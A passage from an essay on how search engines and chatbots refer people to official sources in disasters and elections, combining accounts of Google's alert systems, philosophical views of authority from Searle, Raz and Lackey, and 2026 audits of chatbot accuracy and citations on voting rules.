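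YouTube can remove a topic panel at any time. When Jurg and colleagues repeated their January 2025 tests in April, the COVID-19 banner at the top of the results was gone in most cases, though a box from the World Health Organization remained further down. The climate change panel, however, appeared in more languages than before, including Korean and Turkish. In an earlier version of its help page, YouTube said it was working to bring panels to more countries. It has since removed that statement but still warns that panels may not be available everywhere.

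Viewers can now also permanently dismiss the panel on a given topic. That is reasonable for the moon landing, where the facts won't change, but it would be a poor design for voting, because someone who dismissed the panel during a primary wouldn't see the new deadlines for the November election.

### When someone decides that a crisis has begun

Google decides when to issue an SOS Alert. It says it weighs factors including internet connectivity in the affected area, the impact on the ground, and whether governments and other authoritative organisations have published anything it can show. Its teams around the world collect material from government agencies, first responders, trusted media outlets and NGOs. Google adds information from its own services, such as Google News and the navigation app Waze.

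Two of these factors could work against people who badly need help. Google doesn't explain how it weighs connectivity, but if a poor connection counts against an alert, a town whose networks have partly failed may be less likely to get one. The requirement for official content is easier to defend, since an alert with nothing reliable in it would be useless or harmful, but it means a slow agency can delay the alert during the hours when there is the least reliable information to counter rumours.

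What users see depends on where they are. Only people near the crisis who have the Google app and have turned on location can get a notification. Someone farther away who searches for the crisis may see a donation link instead of emergency phone numbers. This is sensible for most people, but not for someone in another state looking for an emergency number for a parent near the crisis.

Google doesn't guarantee an alert for every major crisis. According to its help page, an alert may be missing because the search is too broad, because Google is still gathering and verifying information, or because it has no plans to issue one. A resident who sees no alert can't tell which reason applies, or whether there is no danger. The page also doesn't specify who ends an alert or why.

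With Public Alerts, which date from 2012, Google leaves the decision to warn users to outside agencies. An agency publishes a warning in a feed using the Common Alerting Protocol, a standard format that lets software read the warning and determine where and when it applies. Google then shows it to people who search from the affected area or for a place inside it. Matias (2026), in *How governments and organizations are leveraging Google’s AI breakthroughs for crisis resilience*, says the alerts come from authorities in more than 90 countries, including the US National Weather Service and the UK's Met Office. Google accepts alerts only from their original author or from a partner with the right to distribute them.

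The agency also controls how a public alert ends. Google tells agencies to issue a new message, marked "Update" or "Cancel", that refers to the published alert, rather than edit the alert itself. Agencies should also remove stale alerts from the feed. If an agency forgets to cancel a warning, Google may keep showing it until it expires or the agency removes it.

Testing carries a similar risk. Google's *Launch and maintain your Alerts* asks agencies to publish test alerts in their normal feed, with a "Test" status that hides them from the public, and to include at least one test update, cancellation or all-clear. This is a good way to check the whole route, but the tests stay hidden only if the agency fills in the status field correctly. Still, public alerts have an advantage over SOS Alerts for small-town residents, because the local agency can warn about a flood that Google's staff would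 not consider a major crisis.

Google's flood and fire alerts start with its own models. For floods, Google forecasts the river's level and shows an alert if the water is above a warning level or will probably rise above it. Where Google partners with the official agency that manages floods, that agency sets the warning level. Google removes the alert when it is no longer active, and says it coordinates with official flood alerts.

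Officials have less of a role in detecting fires. A model draws the fire's boundary from satellite images, and Matias says the service covers 34 countries. Google describes the boundaries as approximate and says a real fire may not appear, for example because of clouds or because it is too small for satellites to detect. It tells users to check official sources, which is important because the boundary shows where the fire is burning, but local officials decide who has to leave. Google's *Forecasting & alerts* says the maps come with safety information from local authorities, including information about shelters and evacuations.

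Google's excessive heat warnings follow a fixed rule. The heat must be dangerous on the National Weather Service's index, be above normal for the location, and last at least two consecutive days. Requiring above-normal heat probably reduces unnecessary warnings, but a city where dangerous heat is normal in July may get none.

During an earthquake, there is no time to wait for an official warning. In much of the world, Google uses Android phones as small seismometers and sends alerts to people the shaking hasn't yet reached. Matias reports that millions of users received such alerts during the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026. Kerns (2026) reports in *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter* that Google expanded the system in October 2026 from 98 countries and regions to more than 200. These alerts aren't redirects, since Google itself is the source. Replacing them with a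 link to an agency that can't publish before the shaking starts would make little sense.

### Chatbots during a disaster

As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have announced a comparable disaster trigger for ChatGPT or Gemini. Both products have features for personal crises, such as Gemini's hotline card and a ChatGPT feature that lets adults name a trusted contact for it to alert. Android Authority's *ChatGPT can now alert your 'Trusted Contact' in critical moments* (2026) reports that OpenAI also uses human reviewers to decide whether a conversation suggests a safety concern. But these features depend on what the user writes, so someone in an evacuation zone who asks for a soup recipe would not trigger them.

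The forecaster AccuWeather launched an app for ChatGPT in March 2026. The app includes government advisories alongside forecasts, according to the trade magazine Roofing Contractor (2026). Engadget's *AccuWeather is now available inside ChatGPT* indicates that users have to connect the app first, so it will mostly help people who already pay attention to the weather.

*Voluntary public alerting is on the rise*, by Christian, proposes that real events trigger the redirect. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would continuously receive official CAP alerts. If a user was in or near the area of a life-threatening warning, the chatbot would show the agency's message without waiting for a question, or at least show it prominently when the user asked about current conditions. The AI company would not write warnings, change their substance or decide when to issue them.

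Christian runs the nonprofit that operates the World Meteorological Organization's alert hub, and so has an interest in wider use of these alerts, but the practical case for using them is good. Christian points out that anyone may republish the alerts with attribution, a rough location is often enough to match them to users, and a company needs no separate arrangement with each country. In the United States, FEMA (2020) offered its feed free to organisations that signed an agreement.

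Christian limits the proposal to emergencies serious enough for a siren. This partly answers the reasonable objection that phones already sound an alarm for the worst emergencies, and that people who get too many warnings may learn to ignore them. The objection is weaker against the other half of the proposal, which is to show the official alert when someone asks. People who have heard an alarm often want to know what it means for them, and a chatbot may give them the wrong answer.

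KSFR's *Don't let poor AI information lead you astray* (2026) describes a passenger who, after storms diverted a flight to Memphis, asked Gemini whether there was a ground stop at Dallas-Fort Worth airport. Gemini said there wasn't. The journalist in the next seat searched Google, scrolled past the AI-written results and found a Federal Aviation Administration page saying that all flights into and out of the airport had halted. This is one person's account, and the order may have been only minutes old, but the official page was already the first ordinary search result.

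A Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) feed would help most with the kind of mistake Grok made in July 2025, when it told people in Hawaii that the tsunami warning was over. Grok had to infer the warning's status from text it had found. If an official CAP feed had carried the warning, software could have checked it for a "Cancel" message or an expiry time before Grok answered.

OpenAI would have to build such a system more or less from scratch. Google already receives CAP alerts and matches them to users' locations for Search, Maps and Android, so it has a much weaker technical excuse for leaving them out of Gemini. If Gemini does lack such a trigger, someone who searches Google for a flooded town gets the agency's warning, while someone who asks Gemini about the same town gets it only if the model happens to search for it.

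## What makes a source authoritative

A flood warning and a notice about a polling place may both come from official bodies, but people have different reasons to rely on them. They rely on the city clerk's notice because the clerk decides where the polling place is, and on the flood agency's warning because the agency predicts the water level better than they can. A voter who gets the clerk's decision from Democracy Works is relying on that organization's record-keeping.

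A source can be authoritative because it decides a matter, has expertise in it, or compiles what others have decided. The word "official" does not distinguish among these. A chatbot that treats every government page as equally authoritative will sometimes mistake one body's opinion for another body's decision.

### Sources that decide

Most statements are true or false because of facts that exist whether or not anyone states them. The philosopher John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), describes an exception called declarations, which bring about the facts they state. If an employer says "You're fired", the employee loses the job because the employer said so. A declaration normally requires an institution, such as a company or a state, and a speaker who holds the right position in it, so the same words from a colleague have no effect.

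The Kalamazoo clerk who moves voting from a school to a library is making a declaration in this sense. The library becomes the polling place because the clerk lawfully chose it. Someone could question whether the clerk had the power to choose it, or chose wisely, but not whether the clerk correctly identified the polling place.

Umpires and judges make claims about facts and also settle them. An umpire who calls a runner out is claiming that a fielder tagged the runner in time, and a replay may show otherwise. But if the call survives any appeal, the runner is out even if the call was wrong. Searle argues that a dispute about the facts has to end somewhere so that the next step can go ahead. Election certification works in much the same way. The officials who certify a count may have counted wrongly, but their certificate determines the winner unless a recount or a court changes it.

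A county's evacuation order determines whether a resident's zone is under an order, but not whether the sea will reach the house. The same distinction applies to Grok's false all-clear in Hawaii. Whether the tsunami warning was still in force depended entirely on the authorities that issued it, so Grok was wrong however small the waves turned out to be.

A chatbot usually has access only to a record of a decision. A clerk's web page reports what the clerk decided, and it becomes false if nobody updates it after the decision changes. States United recommends state election websites partly because the office that publishes a registration deadline also administers it, so a change appears there first. It adds that no other kind of source has the same legal responsibility for what it publishes about a voter's own jurisdiction. These are good reasons to look there first, but they mostly show that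 the office is well placed to report the deadline. Legislatures usually set registration deadlines and courts sometimes change them, so the election office is often reporting somebody else's decision.

### Sources that know

The National Weather Service predicts where a hurricane will make landfall but can't decide it, so its forecast is expert testimony and may turn out to be wrong. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman's definition of an expert as someone with extensive true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. Forecasters fit this definition well because they must apply what they know to each new storm.

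People who aren't experts need some way to recognise an expert. Lackey cites Sarah McGrath's point that this is easiest when there is an independent check that nobody seriously disputes. Weather forecasts have one, because anyone can compare them with where the storm went. A private company with a better record than the government's forecasters would deserve more trust about the storm's path, but it still couldn't order anyone to leave.

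Goldman also separates the main questions in a field from questions about the evidence and how leading experts assess it. A chatbot that has read the latest bulletins may report forecasters' views well even if it is bad at forecasting. Its answers are useful to a coastal resident as long as they identify the source of the forecast.

### Sources that compile

A compiler such as Democracy Works gets its authority from the officials whose decisions it records, and keeps it only while its records match those decisions. If it lists the school as the polling place after the clerk has chosen the library, its record is wrong, even if the school would have been the better choice. When its staff use state law to work out an unconfirmed date, readers have to trust their knowledge of election law as well as their record-keeping.

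AP's running vote count on election night is a compilation, while its announcement of a winner is an expert judgement that the trailing candidates can no longer catch up. AP "declares" winners in the everyday sense but not in Searle's, because its call has no legal force. If the final count put another candidate ahead, AP would have been wrong. Officials who certified a mistaken total would also be wrong, but their certificate would stand until someone with the power to change it did so.

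A chatbot can tell the user in one sentence that AP has called the race for a candidate and that officials have not yet certified the result. AP's call is enough for most people asking who won, but a campaign worker asking about a recount also needs to know that the result isn't certified, because the time for requesting a recount may depend on an official step that AP's call doesn't trigger.

### Raz on when to follow an authority

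Even if a source is plainly the right one, it isn't obvious how far to follow it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, sets out Raz's answer, which has three main premises:

1. An authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
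2. The normal way to show that someone has authority over other people is to show that they would act on those reasons better by accepting the directives as binding than by working things out for themselves. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.
3. An authority's directive replaces at least some of a person's own reasons. The person does not add it to the others and weigh them all together.

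McBride illustrates the account with a law that sets which side of the road to drive on. Drivers already have reason to avoid collisions, and they avoid them better by obeying the law than by guessing what others will do. They don't weigh the law against their own preference for one side.

Raz adds two conditions. The first is that people must be able to know that the authority meets the standard. Placani criticises this requirement in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The second is that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. This second condition explains why an election office may tell people where to vote but not whom to vote for, even if it would choose better than they do.

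The three premises fit the Kalamazoo voter. The voter wants to cast a ballot that counts, has no independent way to work out the location, and gains nothing by weighing the clerk's choice against the school's better parking. Some critics think Raz explains this authority wrongly. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis doesn't explain what makes a democratic authority legitimate. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that democratic authority can't come entirely from the soundness of its decisions. The critics have a point, since a voter who could prove that the school was the better site would still have to vote at the library. Raz's defenders can reply that once the clerk has chosen, voters comply best with their own reasons by going to the library, even if the choice was a poor one. On both views, a chatbot should send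 the voter to the library.

The coastal resident's case is harder because an evacuation order combines a decision with a forecast. In his main objection to Raz, which McBride quotes, Stephen Darwall imagines a person who would prepare better for retirement by simply following a financial expert's instructions. Raz's standard seems to give the expert authority, yet the expert has no right to be obeyed. *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (Darwall, 2011) argues that such benefits are "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. By the same argument, a county's better understanding of storm surge would make it only a good adviser to its residents.

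Raz replies that the financial expert has authority over what to believe, not over what to do. Once the client believes the expert about which fund is best, the client knows as much as the expert on that point, and an order to buy it would add nothing. But some directives also coordinate many people's actions or draw a precise line where none existed. An evacuation order does both, by setting which streets must empty and getting people onto the roads in time. Even a resident who is sure the house will stay dry therefore has a reason to leave that a forecast alone would not give, because traffic planners and rescuers expect the zone to be empty.

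However, the order can't replace all of the resident's reasons. Officials base it on what they know about the whole zone, and they may not know that one resident depends on an oxygen machine or that the only road out of one street has already flooded. It is hard to see how the order could replace reasons they never considered. But people are often too quick to think they are the exception. A chatbot should give such a resident the order first and then help with the difficulty, for instance by finding the county's number for medical transport, without reopening the question of whether the storm is bad enough to justify the order.

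Raz's account doesn't apply directly to an AI product such as ChatGPT, which isn't a voter or a flood-zone resident and gets no instructions from the clerk. But when the product writes an answer, it can either rely on what the clerk says or weigh it against other evidence.

### Whether a source's word should replace one's own judgement

Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's account from action to belief. As Lackey describes this view, an authority's testimony replaces the listener's other reasons rather than being weighed alongside them as further evidence. Those reasons still exist but no longer count. The listener is justified in treating someone as an authority after conscientiously judging that doing so is more likely to lead to the truth than working the matter out alone.

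The strongest argument for deferring to an official source is accuracy. As an invented example, suppose that a county's pages are right about 99% of voting questions, that a chatbot's own reasoning is right about 90%, that their mistakes are independent, and that every question has only two possible answers. Over 1,000 questions, they would disagree about 108 times, with the county right in 99 of those cases and the chatbot in nine. If the chatbot overruled the county in some of these cases without knowing which of them was right, it would lose about 11 correct answers for every one it gained, so it would do better never to overrule the county.

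Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green about three-quarters of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time if their guesses are unrelated to the order of the flashes.

Lackey objects that someone who sets aside all other evidence in favor of an authority's word can't reject even an outrageous claim. Zagzebski replies with the example of a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. The patient is more confident that this is too many pills than that the doctor is a good guide, so the doctor stops being an authority. But Lackey points out that the patient can notice the advice is absurd only by using the knowledge that the doctor's word was supposed to replace. That seems right, and it means the patient has been weighing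 evidence all along.

Lackey also shows that the argument from accuracy doesn't require anyone to discard evidence. A listener could treat the authority's word as evidence that outweighs all other evidence, and would be right as often as someone who discarded the rest. A listener could be right even more often by following the authority except when they know it is wrong. In the invented example, a chatbot that caught one of the county's nine correctable errors and otherwise followed the county would be more accurate than the county.

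Hexsel defends a narrower version of Zagzebski's position, in which a person may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. For a chatbot, the question is then whether it can recognise those cases. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models in June 2026 with voters' questions about ten states. The models often gave definite answers about rules that were conditional or had recently changed. The researchers chose several of the states because their rules were changing, so the results probably exaggerate the problem nationwide. They still suggest that a model's confidence is a poor reason to contradict an election office.

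Lackey therefore has the better theory, but a chatbot should behave almost as Zagzebski recommends. It should depart from the official answer only for reasons a user could check, such as a later court ruling or a date showing that the official page is for the last election, and it should tell the user what it found.

Good reasons for doubt also depend on the kind of source. New satellite images can show that a weather forecast is wrong, but once the clerk has chosen the library as the polling place, evidence about parking or population can't show that it isn't. The chatbot can doubt only whether the clerk had the power to choose, whether the record is accurate and whether the decision is still in force. This distinction also helps with Lackey's complaint that replacing one's own reasons with an authority's gives no guidance when two authorities disagree. If they disagree over a decision,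 the chatbot can check which of them had the power to make it and which decision came last.

### Pointing, repeating and believing

A chatbot that tells a voter to check the clerk's website is pointing to a source, and claims only that the website is a good place to look. If it writes "The clerk's website lists the library as your polling place", it is repeating the source, and its answer is wrong if the website lists somewhere else. If it adds the library's address to the voter's calendar and works out when to leave home, it is relying on the clerk's information being true. For this purpose, a model believes something if it builds further answers on it, although philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs.

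People can also pass on a claim without believing it. Lackey describes a Creationist teacher who reliably teaches that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus* without believing it, so the students learn something true from someone who doubts it. Similarly, a chatbot can report a deadline from a county's page and add that state law appears to give a different one. The voter then gets an accurate report of what the county says and learns of a discrepancy that needs checking.

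A speaker can also believe a source without being in a position to speak for it. In another of Lackey's examples, an oncologist who has seen none of the test results tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, because a competent colleague told her the diagnosis. Lackey argues that the oncologist may know the diagnosis but shouldn't simply assert it, because an expert must be able to answer the patient's questions. A chatbot that has only an address from a database is in a similar position. It can name the library, but it may not know whether the voter can still return a mail ballot at the school. If it names the clerk as its source, the voter at least knows whom to ask.

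A chatbot's links show where it sends users, but not whether its answers are accurate. In the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, government sources made up 95% of the citations from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but only 38% of those from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Yet these were the two most accurate models, with complete and correct answers to 89% and 84% of the ordinary voting questions in English. The test covered only six models, which is too few to show that official links make no difference. Answers without citations did much worse, and only a third were complete. That may be because the model hadn't searched, rather than because the links were missing.

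### The date on a Pennsylvania envelope

Pennsylvania requires mail voters to sign and date a declaration on the return envelope. For years, courts issued conflicting rulings on whether counties had to reject ballots without a proper date. Officials discarded more than 10,000 ballots over missing dates in 2022, according to Reuters' *Supreme Court asks Trump administration views on Pennsylvania mail-in ballot dispute* (2026). In August 2025, a unanimous panel of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, ruled that rejecting a ballot for this reason violates the US Constitution, according to the ACLU's *Eakin v. Adams County Board of Elections (Amicus)* (2025). A state court had reached a similar conclusion in 2024.

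Election officials still wanted voters to write the date. WPSU's *Pennsylvania’s mail ballot dating rules have been in flux for years* (2026), published before the May primary, told voters to fill in the current date, not their birthday, which had been a common mistake. It also explained that counties couldn't reject a ballot for a missing or wrong date, although appeals could change that.

The voter may therefore be asking whether to date the envelope, or whether the county will throw out a ballot because they forgot to. Voters should date the envelope, but under the rulings then in force, the county would not throw out a ballot for a missing date. De la Fuente and colleagues asked the models whether a Pennsylvania voter would hear about a mistake on a mail ballot. Every model wrongly answered, in English, Spanish or both, that a date error alone could get the ballot rejected. A voter who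 had already mailed an undated envelope might have given up or made a needless trip to the county office.

A chatbot could make the opposite mistake by concluding from the ruling that the voter can leave the date out. Raz's account gives the voter better guidance, because someone who follows the instruction without weighing whether the date serves any purpose has a valid ballot however the appeals turn out.

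The appeals also show why an official document may not be authoritative on the question at hand. The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in October 2025, and Judge Phipps, joined by five other judges, dissented in *Eakin v. Adams County Board of Elections*. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In December 2026, the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* told the justices that the ruling was incorrect and urged them to hear the case.

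All of these are official documents by people who know election law, but none of them changed what counties could do with an undated ballot. In Searle's terms, they are arguments that the umpire got the call wrong. The panel's ruling is the call, and it stands until a court with the power to overturn it does so. A chatbot that finds the December brief can report it as the federal government's view. If it treats the brief as the law, it may tell a voter that the county can reject a ballot it has to count.

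Utah has a similar gap between an instruction and the penalty for ignoring it. Mail voters there are supposed to write four identifying digits on their ballot, but in 2026 officials could check the signature instead if the digits were missing. When asked directly about this rule, the models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the signature check. The models often had access to the exception but tended to omit it unless the user knew to ask about the rule.

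### Five days in Arizona

When Arizona officials can't match the signature on a mail ballot to the one on file, the voter has a short time to confirm it, a process known as curing. For elections that included a federal office, the deadline used to be five business days after election day, but the legislature temporarily changed it to five calendar days for elections from 2024 to 2026. For the election of Tuesday, November 3, 2026, this moved the deadline from Tuesday, November 10 to Sunday, November 8, so a voter who relied on the old rule and waited until Monday would have been too late.

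Of the six models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested, all but Gemini 3.5 Flash wrongly gave the old deadline. No court case or political dispute had made the rule uncertain. Even the best model did unusually badly on Arizona, and the gap between models was small, so the researchers suspect that up-to-date information was hard to find.

A model could have made this mistake while deferring to a genuine source. The legislature has the power to set the deadline, and it wrote the older statute. But it later passed an act suspending that statute for this election, so the model needed to check which law was in force. A current notice from the county election office would have been more useful than the older statute, even though the county only reports and applies the rule.

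Models made a similar error about Minnesota, where they often cited an old rule that the witness to an absentee ballot must be a notary or a registered Minnesota voter. Since 2024, any US citizen aged 18 or over has been allowed to be the witness. The researchers give no end date for that change, so a model that learns the new rule can keep using it. Arizona's change, however, covers elections only through 2026, so unless the legislature extends it, a model that has learned to answer "five calendar days" will be wrong again in 2028.

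## How often chatbots point to official sources, and whether it helps

An Arizona voter who gets the wrong curing deadline from a chatbot may still find the right one if the same answer links to the county election office. The voter has to open the link and read far enough to notice the difference, and the county's page has to be correct. In 2026, several groups measured how often chatbots provide such links, but there is much less evidence on how often voters open them.

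### How often a chatbot names the official site

States United asked ChatGPT and Google's AI simple questions, such as how to register to vote in Michigan or when Arizona holds its primary. Two researchers collected 402 responses in January and February 2026, nearly all of them about Arizona, Michigan or Pennsylvania. They used the free version of ChatGPT without logging in, Google in a private browser window, and Google through an account with a history of visiting sites that cast doubt on elections. They recorded whether each response mentioned the state's official election website and whether it gave a direct link.

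ChatGPT mentioned the state site in 39.4% of its responses, including 88.2% of those about the nearest polling place and 33.6% of the rest. Google's written summaries mentioned it 55.6% of the time, with rates of 100% for polling places and 50% for other questions. Some of these percentages come from very few answers. They are consistent with 17 ChatGPT answers about polling places, 15 of which mentioned the site, and nine Google summaries in total. A handful of different answers would have changed those rates noticeably, but ChatGPT's gap between polling places and other subjects is too wide to be explained by the small number of answers.

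ChatGPT nearly always linked directly to the state site when it mentioned it, but Google's summaries often didn't. On subjects other than polling places, half of Google's summaries mentioned the site but only about a quarter linked to it, which would have left many voters to find it themselves.

Links to official sources were rarest in answers about candidates, where they would have been most useful. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list in 88.9% of its answers. Arizona accounted for much of the problem, because it had at least nine declared candidates and more could still file. A state's filing records would show who is running, yet in nearly every test condition, no answer about candidates linked to a state election site. ChatGPT's answers about governor's races averaged more than five links to Wikipedia. Both products usually gave poor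 answers without referring voters to the state, though they did refer them there when they had no answer, as with polling places.

ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 39.4% of its answers, but many of the others probably cited a government page. Its responses averaged about ten links each, and 41.5% of the 3,481 links in the whole study led to state or local government sites. States United measured whether an answer directs voters to the state's election website, which is narrower and arguably more useful than whether it contains any official link. A citation after a sentence only shows where a fact came from, and the reader still has to work out which of ten links to trust.

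The same distinction matters for Google's switch from summaries to bare lists of links in early February. The share of responses that mentioned a state election site fell from 55.6% to zero because a bare list has no sentences in which to recommend one. Losing that guidance matters, but less than the drop to zero suggests, because the lists still averaged 1.6 links to state government in the private window and 1.9 in the account with the sceptical history.

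States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed. The reasons in its reply included accuracy, publishers' concerns and making AI search easier to monetise, and States United treats this as Google acknowledging a commercial motive. Google may well have had commercial motives, but the reply is very weak evidence of them, because a language model has no special knowledge of why its developer changed a product and can produce a plausible reason for almost anything.

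On some subjects, voters may have been better off without AI search summaries. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The AI summaries above search results left the falsehoods unchallenged more often than the ordinary results did, while chatbots did so less often. The questions concerned current events, so the findings apply better to rumours about rigged voting machines than to questions about registration deadlines.

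De la Fuente and colleagues measured referrals on questions closer to such rumours. They asked ordinary voter questions and five leading ones about each of ten states, including how many noncitizens vote in Michigan and whether someone could hack Arizona's voting machines. Users were redirected to official sources in 81% of English answers and 69% of Spanish ones. Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 sent users to reliable sources more than 90% of the time in both languages, while Meta's Muse Spark did so only about 40% of the time. An AI model scored the answers, and analysts who checked a 5% sample judged the scoring to be at least 92% accurate.

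These rates are far higher than ChatGPT's 39.4% in the States United test, but the scoring was also looser. An external link or any authoritative source could count, and news media supplied 40% of the citations. The higher rates therefore don't establish that chatbots refer suspicious users to officials more readily than they refer users who just want to register.

### Whether official citations go with correct answers

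Even if voters never open an official link, its presence might indicate that the answer is sound. The same study's ordinary voter questions can help test this. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote 15 for each state and asked all of them in English and Spanish. Together with the leading questions, these produced 2,400 answers from six models. The researchers used official sources to compile a full correct answer to each ordinary question. An AI model checked the chatbots' answers for omissions and errors, and then seven analysts scored them by hand. The analysts judged 71% of the English answers and 55% of the Spanish ones accurate and complete.

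Most of the difference between the languages came from omissions. Spanish answers were often right on the main point but left out a deadline, an exception or one of the accepted forms of ID. Only 42% of the Spanish answers on whether a person could vote by mail were complete, compared with 77% of the English answers.

A model's reliance on government sources didn't predict its score. Government pages made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations but only 38% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, and these were the two most accurate models. Across the same 300 prompts, Gemini produced 2,648 citations and GPT-5.5 produced 867, so Gemini still cited government pages slightly more often (roughly 1,000 times, compared with 820). It also cited a great many civic groups and commercial sites. The comparison suggests that adding sources such as Ballotpedia did little harm, but it doesn't suggest that a model can do without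 official pages.

The scoring rules also complicate the comparison, because an answer that raised an exception could get the top mark only if it sent the voter to the state or county wherever the specifics mattered. A model could therefore improve its accuracy score by referring people, so the study can't fully separate accuracy from referral.

The absence of any citation was a much clearer warning, especially in Spanish, where fewer than one in ten such answers were complete.

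Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, reported a seemingly opposite result: buried factual errors were most likely in the answers that looked most professional and had the most impressive citations. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* describes the May study, in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. The two findings could both be true, because an answer without citations may come from a model that never searched, while a long answer with a dozen citations makes more claims and so has more chances to get one wrong. However, Forum AI used its own model to grade the answers, and "professional-looking" is hard to define.

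A chatbot can also cite the right agency but give a link that no longer works. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, whose researchers had questioned chatbots while posing as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories. The chatbots disputed every theory, even under repeated pressure, but 32.5% of the responses had a factual error and 34.7% had a problem with a citation, according to MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026). Norden said that many of the broken links went to the Justice Department or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and that in many cases the administration had taken the pages down.

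### How many answers need correcting

A referral helps users most when the chatbot has given them a wrong answer. Estimates of how often that happens range from 0% to 40%.

Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search. Researchers copied questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to the products for 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

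Forum AI's October figure was much higher. AFP reported that the company had tested eight models and found at least one factual error in almost 40% of their answers to election questions, with more mistakes on voting logistics than on candidates. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave November 3 as the last day to request a mail ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real deadline. Claude described Representative Don Davis of North Carolina as a former school superintendent, confusing him with someone else. Both errors count towards the 40%, although the Pennsylvania one could keep someone from voting and the one about Davis probably wouldn't. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) points out that AFP gave neither the number of questions nor the scoring method, which makes the figure hard to assess.

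| Study in 2026 | Questions | Answers with a problem | What counted as a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, January and February | Basic voting questions, mostly in three states | 0% | Any claim that official sites contradicted |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June | Voting rules in ten states, in English | 12% | Outdated or inaccurate information |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October | Voting logistics | 13.9% | A stated fact that was outdated or wrong |
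| Forum AI, October, as reported by AFP | Elections in general | Almost 40% | At least one factual error |
| Brennan Center, discussed by Hendrix in August | Election conspiracy theories | About a third | At least one factual error |

States United may have found no errors in the 402 later responses because the products improved over the winter. In a preliminary round in September and October 2025, it had found errors in 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. But at least 79 of the later responses were Google's bare lists of links, which made no claims that could be false. The questions were also fairly easy. De la Fuente and colleagues asked harder questions, such as what happens to a voter who moved and missed the deadline to update an address, and they chose several states because the rules there were changing.

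The 5.9% figure is the most useful for judging referrals because it counts only mistakes that could affect whether someone manages to vote. It excludes answers that are true but incomplete, which de la Fuente and colleagues put at 16% in English. Some of those omissions are harmless, but others are not, such as failing to mention provisional ballots to a voter who has forgotten their ID and is about to go home.

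Spanish speakers need referrals more than English speakers do but probably benefit less from them. Innovating for the Public Good found that 32% of Spanish answers about voting were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% in English. Only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish, so a voter who clicks may land on a page they can't read.

### Banners outside the tests

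These audits provide almost no evidence about Claude's referral banner. De la Fuente and colleagues tested Claude and four other models through an API, where the banner doesn't appear, and they acknowledge that voters using the apps may see different answers. States United tested consumer products but not Claude.

Innovating for the Public Good also worked partly through an API. In NPR's report, it replied to Anthropic that Claude's API and web answers were comparable. That supports the error rate of one in three but does not show how many voters would have seen a link to TurboVote.

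Inc.'s *AI Chatbots Like GPT-4 Share Harmful Misinformation, Study Says* reports that Google made a similar objection to the AI Democracy Projects' 2024 test of Gemini. Pointing out that a banner was missing does little to defend the answers themselves, since a banner doesn't correct a wrong deadline beside it. The companies could settle much of the argument by publishing how often their banners appear. Outside researchers could also type a few hundred questions into the apps and count the banners.

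The tests also came too early to measure the effect of data integration. Both States United and de la Fuente and colleagues collected their answers months before October, when OpenAI announced that it had added Democracy Works' data to ChatGPT. Their figures describe ChatGPT when it relied mostly on web search, and it may since have become more accurate on deadlines and polling places.

### Whether people open the links

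The best data on clicks cover Google searches of all kinds. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 US adults who agreed to share them. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* summarizes the main results from nearly 69,000 searches in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary search result in 15% of searches without an AI summary and 8% of searches with one. They clicked a link inside the summary about 1% of the time.

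Part of this difference may come from the searches rather than the summaries. If Google tends to show summaries for questions with short answers, people might have clicked less on those searches anyway. The 1% figure also covers every subject, and a voter with a deadline has more reason to read the source than someone checking the height of a mountain. A banner is also easier to notice than a small citation, and it tells readers what they can do on the linked site.

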